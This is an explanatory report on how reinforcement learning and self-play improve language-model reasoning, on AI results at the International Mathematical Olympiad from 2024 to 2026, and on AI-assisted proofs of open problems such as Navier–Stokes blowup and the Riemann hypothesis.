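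Longer training on more varied problems can also help. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia used a method they called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics tests where the starting model already did well, pass@128 often stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment did not test what reward can do for a plain base model.

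Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model attempted every training problem 256 times, and they picked 20 that it could barely solve or had just failed to solve. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20, then rewarded checked answers on a range of problems chosen to suit its new level.

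The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 test problems, counted across the five models. After the curriculum, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

Two things weaken this result. First, Cai and colleagues didn't test the effect of the stronger model's solutions without the later reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from imitation. Second, the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models scored 0% on its first attempt at the 2024 AIME, although its developer, DeepSeek, had reported 86%. The test conditions, perhaps a tight limit on length, must have lowered its score, and some of the apparently new abilities may be ones the models already had, which training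 made usable under those conditions.

### Combining skills

A model can also become able to solve new problems by getting better at their individual steps. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, of the time. At 70% per step, it does so about 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with invented systems of rules. In one, modelled on the rotors of an Enigma machine, the model adds two three-letter strings letter by letter, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, and wrapping around from Z to A. For example, ACZ plus BBC is BDB.

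In one experiment, models with 3 to 12 billion parameters trained only on single steps, such as one addition, and were then tested on chains of two to five steps. Before training, each model had failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously mastered.

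In these chains, the model only has to repeat an operation on its previous result. When a problem requires combining different skills, practising them separately helps much less. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but usually failed problems that needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems requiring a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same with tasks on data structures, such as lists of numbers. Training on the separate operations didn't reliably improve performance on the combined tasks, but training on the combined tasks improved performance on both.

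Once a model has practised some combinations, it can often handle longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. It then tested models on chains of three problems, after training either on single problems or on chains of two:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training on single problems | Accuracy after training on chains of two |
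|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Researchers disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. In 2025, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model with 8 billion parameters, one at a time, 24 invented functions that change strings of letters. Rewarding the model for applying two functions in a row then raised its accuracy on three in a row from almost zero to about 30%. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems helped very little. The researchers concluded that reward had taught the model a new skill.

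*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit easily with this. Its models could do each part of an algebra problem, but rewarding them on problems with three to five parts had no effect unless they had first seen worked examples with two parts, in which case they improved substantially. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which a model may sometimes solve by chance, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* might never have solved the longer problems, leaving no success to reward. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses functions on strings as Yuan and colleagues did, likewise found that rewarding a model helped it handle combinations of new lengths after it had studied worked examples of combinations.

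Reward can also lead a model to combine familiar parts in new arrangements. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions vary in structure. For instance, $(8-2)\times(5+1)$ has two separate halves, while $8-(2\times(5+1))$ nests one operation inside another. The trained models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on and used structures they had not met in training. They learned balanced structures before deeply nested ones and continued to have trouble with some of the nested ones.

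### What pass@k can and cannot settle

When a model's pass@256 falls, training has made it less likely to solve some problems even in 256 attempts. This matters because a developer with a reliable verifier can run hundreds of attempts and keep one that works. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems the model only sometimes solves, so a model that loses these problems can become less useful for search even as its first attempts improve. The paper recommends that developers treat keeping rare solutions, making good ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, because a reward for right answers mixes them.

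A rise in pass@256 is harder to interpret. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (the 95% upper bound). If it succeeds after training, it may have learned something new, or it may have become better at something it could already do once in 500 attempts. Increasing $k$ doesn't resolve this, because with enough attempts even random typing would produce a proof. The claim that the base model "already had" a solution means little unless the model could find it in a realistic number of attempts.

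The result in the five-step example can support both sides. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time will succeed within 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, so by that test it already had the ability before training. But if the problem had ten steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 170,000 attempts on average, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time would need about 35. Training that raises the rate from 30% to 70% only makes existing skills more reliable, yet it makes problems solvable that were out of reach in practice. The model can then train on the new solutions in the next round, which is how aggregating peak performance could take a system past its original peak.

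Average pass@256 can hide what a model gained from training. If training makes 50 problems solvable and 60 others unsolvable, the average falls. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems, which shows both the gains and the losses.

Pass@k also doesn't directly compare models with humans. Even if training could only make a base model's best attempts routine, those attempts might be better than what people routinely do, or on some problems better than what anyone has done. The experiments in this dispute mostly use models with at most 32 billion parameters and train them for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. They are better evidence of how the method works than of how far it can go in the leading models. The next two sections cover those models' results on olympiads and open problems.

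### Models that write their own problems

Answer keys come from people, and a model that keeps improving will eventually run out of suitable problems. Since 2025, several systems have had the model write problems as well as solve them. This is closer to self-play because the difficulty can rise with the model's ability, as it does in Go. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas a model that invents a problem may not have the correct answer.

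Absolute Zero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, uses a computer to supply the missing answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. This gives three kinds of problem: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If its average success rate on a problem is $s$, the reward is

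$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

so the best problems are very hard but not impossible. This deals with the groups in which every attempt fails by making such problems worthless to set.

R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one that sets mathematics problems and one that solves them. The setter's reward is highest when the solver's answers agree about half the time. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, with no outside check. This is the same voting that let chess models outplay their sources, and it fails in the same way when most of the answers share a mistake. When the researchers compared the majority answers with those of a much stronger model, about 79% were right in the first round. By the third round, when the problems had become harder, the figure had fallen to 63%.

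SPIRAL trains a model to play simple two-player text games against itself, such as a poker game with three cards, and the rules decide who wins. SPICE, from Meta, has the model write questions about documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. The correct answers come from the documents, which people wrote. In Self-play SWE-RL, also from Meta, a model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them, and the software's tests check its work.

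| System | What decides whether an answer is right | Test | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | Running the program | Mathematics and programming | 10.2 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | Majority vote of the model's own answers | Mathematics | 6.5 |
| SPIRAL, 4 billion | Rules of the game | Mathematics | 8.6 |
| SPICE, several models | A source document | Mathematics | 8.9 |
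| Self-play SWE-RL, 32 billion | Software tests | Repairing real bugs | 10.4 |

SPIRAL's result is the most surprising, because the model improved at mathematics by playing poker, without seeing any mathematics problems in training. The researchers think it learned habits useful in both, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. But SPIRAL and most of the other systems started from Qwen models, which can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so some of the gain may not come from the games. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

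None of these systems has improved as steadily or for as long as AlphaGo Zero, which was still improving after weeks of play. R-Zero's models improved for a few rounds and then got worse, with larger models declining later. One would expect this when a model checks its own answers, since each round trains on the errors of the one before. A system that runs programs or tests doesn't have that problem, but it can still run short of worthwhile problems. The model might keep inventing programs that are merely long and confusing, and a reward for difficulty doesn't distinguish these from problems the model would learn something useful from.

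*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) examines a way for a model to produce training answers to problems it can't yet solve in one go. The model first learns to apply one or two functions to a string of letters. To answer a chain of four or five functions, it applies them one at a time, each to its own previous result, and the joined steps become the training example for the whole chain. The method needs no outside verifier as long as the single steps are reliable, but errors accumulate along the chain. A model that gets 99% of steps right labels about 95% of five-step chains correctly, while one that gets 90% right labels only 59% correctly.

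## Competition results: mathematics olympiads

Several experiments described so far tested models on the 2024 AIME. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out, found strong signs that models had already seen those problems in training. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems every July, which largely avoids this.

Each country sends up to six school pupils, all under 20, to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems in algebra, geometry, number theory or combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each problem is worth 7 points, mostly for the proof rather than the answer, so a perfect score is 42. According to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), a record 666 contestants from 117 countries took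 part in 2026. Seven of them scored 42.

About half of IMO contestants get medals. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that the numbers of golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and that a jury sets the boundaries each year to achieve this. A gold medal required at least 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. It therefore shows how well someone did relative to that year's contestants, not that they reached a fixed level.

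### AI results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems together on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, and 58 of the 609 contestants did better. The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) also reports that people first translated the problems into a formal language and that the systems took up to three days on some of them.

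A year later, a Google language model needed neither concession. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems in ordinary language, wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit, and solved five of the six. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five. Each scored 35 points, just enough for gold. In the official rankings, 26 contestants scored higher and 46 scored the same.

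People disputed how official these results were. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* pointed out that the IMO couldn't verify OpenAI's score because the company hadn't entered. Former olympiad medallists reviewed its proofs instead, according to MWN Lifestyle. Coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded Google's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. But *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess solutions on the spot. For students, coordinators use a confidential marking scheme and discuss the marks with each other and with team leaders. *IMO 2025* (2025), a post by someone who attended, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

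This criticism doesn't cast much doubt on the scores, because both companies published proofs that anyone can check. It is harder for outsiders to check how the models produced the proofs. Luong and Lockhart themselves note that the IMO's review covered only the answers, not the system or the process behind them.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

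| Year | System | Score | Conditions | Graders | Gold boundary | People with 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Up to three days per problem, translation by hand | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | 29 | 1 of 609 |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Students' time limit, ordinary language | IMO coordinators | 35 | 5 of 630 |
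| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Students' time limit, ordinary language | Former medallists | 35 | 5 of 630 |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | Set time limit, no human help | IMO organisers | 29 | 7 of 666 |

### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind AlphaProof. AlphaProof combines a language model with the kind of search that AlphaZero used for chess and Go. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

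Proving a theorem can be treated as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts proved so far and the goals that remain. Each move is a tactic, an instruction such as "use induction". The player wins when no goals remain. Slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai show a reward of −1 for each move, so shorter proofs score higher.

Suppose the goal is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The induction tactic replaces this with two goals: prove the claim for $n = 0$, and prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by one of the system's developers, explains that the search passes back only the score of the hardest part. If the first goal needs one more move and the second needs three, the position after the split is therefore worth −3, and the position before it −4. Scoring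 a proof by its hardest remaining part is similar to judging a Go position by its outcome after the opponent's best reply.

Unlike a Go program, AlphaProof can't train on the rules alone. As *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out, it needs problems to solve, and people have written very few in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean, including many variations. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.

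*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats the automatic translation as one of AlphaProof's two main innovations. The translations didn't have to include proofs, since AlphaProof found those itself, or even be accurate. If the translator changes "positive" to "non-negative", the result is a different problem, possibly a false one, but the system can still train on it. A mistranslation would have mattered in the contest, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the original question. This is one reason to have people translate the contest problems.

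The second innovation was further training on the specific problem being attempted. If the ordinary search failed, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, more general versions and facts that might help in a proof. It then trained on these and the original until it solved the original, which is why it needed days. The easier variants gave it successes to learn from while it could not yet solve the original.

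AlphaGeometry 2 combines a program that derives whatever follows from a diagram by the rules of geometry with a language model that suggests extra points or lines to add. The language model was trained on computer-generated examples. On a 2024 IMO problem, the system added a single point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem. It could solve 83% of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

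### Making rare successes routine

The 2025 results fit the argument from peak performance well. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. On his scale, where 50 means "brutal", the five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40. Public models could sometimes solve problems like these before the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 in at least one of four tries. In each try, it wrote 32 solutions and picked the best through a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

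The newer models could submit only one solution per problem, and none of their five proofs had gaps. Epoch AI therefore sees the gold medals as progress in reliability, with no clear sign of a new ability. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models.

AlphaProof's 2024 result is better evidence of something more than aggregation. The system solved a problem that fewer than 1% of contestants solved, after practising on variants that no person had written. Gowers called one of its constructions non-obvious and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Epoch AI found its solution to the hardest problem not very insightful, but thought it notable that the system had solved it at all.

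The sixth problem of 2025 was much harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square (Chen, 2025, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*). The answer is 2,112, well below the obvious guess of 4,048, and no model found it. The problem was in combinatorics, as were both of the problems that the 2024 systems missed. Combinatorics looked like a lasting weakness until the perfect scores of 2026.

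A single perfect score doesn't show that a system solves olympiad problems reliably. A system that solves each problem 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of solving all six, and companies are more likely to announce good results than bad ones. But the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored the full 42 points. If these were 24 independent attempts, a success rate below about 88% per problem would be unlikely. They were not fully independent, since all four models faced the same six problems.

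Gold-level performance has also become cheap. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 out of 42 for about 12 cents. Only 55 of the 666 contestants reached the gold boundary of 29. Leyan Deng of China, however, scored 42 in both 2025 and 2026.

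It is less clear how much of this progress came from checked answers. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. Google's 2025 model also used reinforcement learning, but it had a collection of high-quality solutions, general hints about olympiad problems, and a method for exploring several approaches at once. The contest score doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

### Pooling three contestants

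Suppose three contestants each solve four problems and get nothing for the other two:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| Omar | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Pia | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Best solution to each problem | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |

Under the 2026 medal boundaries, each of the three contestants would get a silver medal. A system that learned to solve every problem that at least one of them could solve would get a perfect score without having any new ideas. In this example, each problem is solved by two of the three contestants, so even a majority vote would get a perfect score if the problems had numerical answers.

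A similar trio exists in the real results for 2026. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists the scores of two teammates, Andrej Ševera and Jovian Soejono, and Chen Yang was on the Chinese team:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ševera | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| Soejono | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| Yang | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| Best solution to each problem | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |

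Together, the three match the seven best contestants in the world. All three solved problems 1, 4 and 5, but problems 2, 3 and 6 each had only one full solution. A vote would fail on those three problems, so the system would need a verifier to pick out the correct solution.

This trio is also a favourable choice. On another team, three contestants all solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and got at most one point on each of the others. Pooling their solutions gives 30, the same as their best individual score. Pooling also adds little to the British scores in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One member of the team scored 42, and taking the best solution to each problem from the other five gives 30, one point more than the best of those five scored. In 2025 all six Chinese contestants solved the first five problems, and only two fully solved the sixth.

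Contestants mostly fail on the same hard problems, so pooling a few contestants' results usually gains much less than the invented example suggests. To do well on those problems, a system needs examples from the few people who solved them, or it has to find solutions itself, as AlphaProof did.

The contest can't show whether a system has surpassed peak human performance. In 2026 some contestants solved every problem, so the best human solution to each one earned full marks. On Cunningham's super-strong standard, even a perfect score would therefore only match the best human performance.

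### What a contest leaves out

The people in this comparison are pupils, not professional mathematicians, and the problems are set at their level. *International Mathematical Olympiad*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the contest requires no calculus or other higher mathematics. Chen, who has worked as a coordinator, found that most correct solutions to one problem were close to the official one. If a model's training data includes decades of olympiad problems, it will often contain an idea similar to the one a new problem requires.

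Contestants also know that a solution exists and that a good pupil can find it in an hour or two, so someone who has filled ten pages with calculation can conclude that there must be a better way and start again. A researcher with an unsolved problem can't draw that conclusion, because the shortest proof might run to hundreds of pages or need a concept that nobody has defined yet, or the statement might be false. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge its limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

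The marks also don't depend on how well a solver understands a problem. The first problem of 2025 was about lines covering a triangle of points. Chen reduces it to a small case in one sentence, by noting that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The Google and OpenAI models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step but still got full marks. Epoch AI attributes the longer argument to a lack of spatial intuition.

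Epoch AI sees one result that could matter outside mathematics. The 2025 models wrote proofs in ordinary language that met the standards of human experts at the first attempt, even though no program can check such proofs directly the way Lean checks formal ones. Models may therefore be able to learn standards that people apply by judgement. But mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a short proof is valid once they have read it carefully, while experts judging a business plan or a research proposal agree much less often.

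## Open problems: what AI has proved in mathematics and computer science

Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems have no known solution, so a model that solves one can't have copied the answer, and it meets Cunningham's super-strong standard on that question. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, though people often guided them.

### Points, fluids and algorithms

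In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four others at distance 1, which gives about $2n$ pairs. With a spacing of one fifth, each inner point has twelve, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$ means that points three steps along one axis and four along the other are also at distance 1. The total rises to about $6n$. Finer grids give even more pairs, but the gain is extremely slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the number of pairs would never exceed $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

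In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős on the unit distance problem, as De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof means that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and arbitrarily large $n$, some arrangements have more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs. Grids, which had looked like the natural answer, are therefore far from the best arrangement.

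The next famous problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. It is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

In early September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for several related equations in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. According to Tao (2026), they extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose forces had not been fully smooth. The method adds a small, fast ripple to a slower flow. The slow flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and then an even finer ripple starts to grow. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely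 many stages fit into a finite time. AI contributed significantly to the argument, Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking it, and the proof passed verification in Lean.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The announcement started a dispute over how to divide credit between people and machines (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Buckmaster compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, but according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, the two use different arguments (described in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

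Two more results followed on 20 November, both for fluids with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks them by how well people have understood them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for Navier–Stokes still needs a proper write-up, but its strategy is clear and is one that experts had expected. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and estimates then show that an exact solution lies nearby. The mathematicians used AI heavily for both results, and both have Lean proofs.

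In computer science, AI improved on algorithms that had seemed close to optimal. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the standard method has taken about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ samples. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that on 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, both for this task and for multiplying whole numbers. Many experts had believed that $n \log n$ was the limit for multiplication.

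On 24 November OpenAI settled how many steps the Fourier transform needs, at least for methods that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) gives the minimum as about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps, with a proof in Lean. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 million steps, compared with 20 million under the FFT's $n\log n$. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method won't necessarily be faster on a real computer.

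A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a whole network with the smallest total weight, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins every town. Since 1995, computer scientists have known a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relied on random choices. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that achieves the same growth rate without random choices. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

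### Prime numbers and the October release

OpenAI published 377 results on 6 October, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. The most important ones concern prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians want to know how far their count can stray from the expected one. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a prime $p$ or a power of $p$, and 0 otherwise. Then

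$$\sum_{n\le x}\Lambda(n) = x-\sum_{\rho}\frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}-\text{small terms}$$

The left side is a weighted count of the primes up to $x$, and the first term on the right is its expected value. Each $\rho$ is a complex number at which the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero. Each $\rho$ adds a wave to the count, whose height grows like $x$ to the power of the real part of $\rho$.

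In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part is always 1/2, which would make the waves as small as possible. When $x$ is a trillion, $x^{1/2}$ is a million, but $x^{0.9}$ is about 63 billion. So a single zero with a real part of 0.9 would eventually disturb the distribution of the primes far more than all the zeros with real part 1/2 combined.

One of OpenAI's October results proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that no zero has a real part above some fixed limit below 1. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that "the vast majority of consequences" of Riemann's hypothesis follow from the weaker statement. The proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered,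 and both then worked with other specialists to understand it.

A second result ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros extremely close to 1 in functions related to zeta. The number theorist Andrew Granville had spent decades trying to prove this. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that people then worked with AI to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version through conversations with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages.

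### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner gave a research version of Anthropic's Claude the Riemann hypothesis to work on. It did not solve the problem, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper, Claude (2026), credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with choosing the problem and providing guidance. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved".

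About three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of it. Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic who had planned since student days to attempt the problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the letter that describes how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. They worked on it from 6 October to 16 November.

They began with what Alpöge calls a toy setting, which appears to be a version of the problem that mathematicians solved in the twentieth century. In its simplest form, it concerns how many solutions an equation such as $y^2=x^3+x+1$ has when you keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime $p$. The number of solutions differs from $p$ by at most $2\sqrt{p}$, so for $p=101$ there are between 81 and 121. The square root corresponds to the real part of 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

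Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from this setting. Going by the timeline in the letter, one was a determinant (a number calculated from a square table of numbers) that OpenAI had published on 6 October. Alpöge recognised it as a limited form of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. The other was a new and surprisingly simple proof of the known theorem. It uses Fourier analysis, calculates the same quantity in two ways, and compares the signs to get the bound.

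Stepanov's argument, from the late 1960s, limits the number of solutions using a polynomial that equals zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,210 has at most 1,210 roots, counting repeated roots. If each solution counts as ten roots, as 3 does for $(x-3)^{10}$, there can be at most 121 solutions. The number of times a root counts is called its multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity relative to the degree gives a better bound.

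The difficulty was doing the same with ordinary whole numbers. You can find the multiplicity of a polynomial's root by differentiating. For example, $(x-3)^{10}$ and its first nine derivatives are all zero at 3. But a whole number has no derivative, so it was unclear what multiplicity could mean. The determinant from October gave only the equivalent of a root of multiplicity one.

To get more, Alpöge and Claude turned to automorphic forms, functions with an enormous amount of symmetry. A simple relative is the theta function:

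$$\theta(t)=\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\pi n^2 t},\qquad \theta(1/t)=\sqrt{t}\;\theta(t)$$

The second equation is a hidden symmetry that makes, for example, the value at 1/4 twice the value at 4. A theta lift uses a more elaborate theta function to turn one automorphic form into another with different symmetries. In the proof, each lift serves the same purpose as one extra unit of multiplicity, so a long chain of lifts can replace a root that repeats many times.

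For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested making the chain $\sqrt{X}$ lifts long, which is a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The hardest uses the chain of lifts, along with much other number theory, to prove an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes in long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sum past that bound. The proof needs no lower bound because the wave such a zero contributes rises as well as falls. The third uses the symmetry of the zeros around 1/2, which means that a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with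 real part 0.6. Ruling out zeros above 1/2 therefore also rules out those below it.

Alpöge chose the problem, saw the connection to Stepanov, and led Claude to the right setting for the analogy. Claude then did more and more of the work, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had little expertise in the kind of automorphic forms the proof needs and has not yet mastered large parts of the proof. Still, Alpöge did far more than type in the question and wait, which is how OpenAI got most of its October results.

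### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge and Claude also drafted the proof in ordinary language, but the draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published only the version in Lean. The Lean version has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and, by volunteers' count, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis.

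| Question | How volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one? | Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical |
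| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

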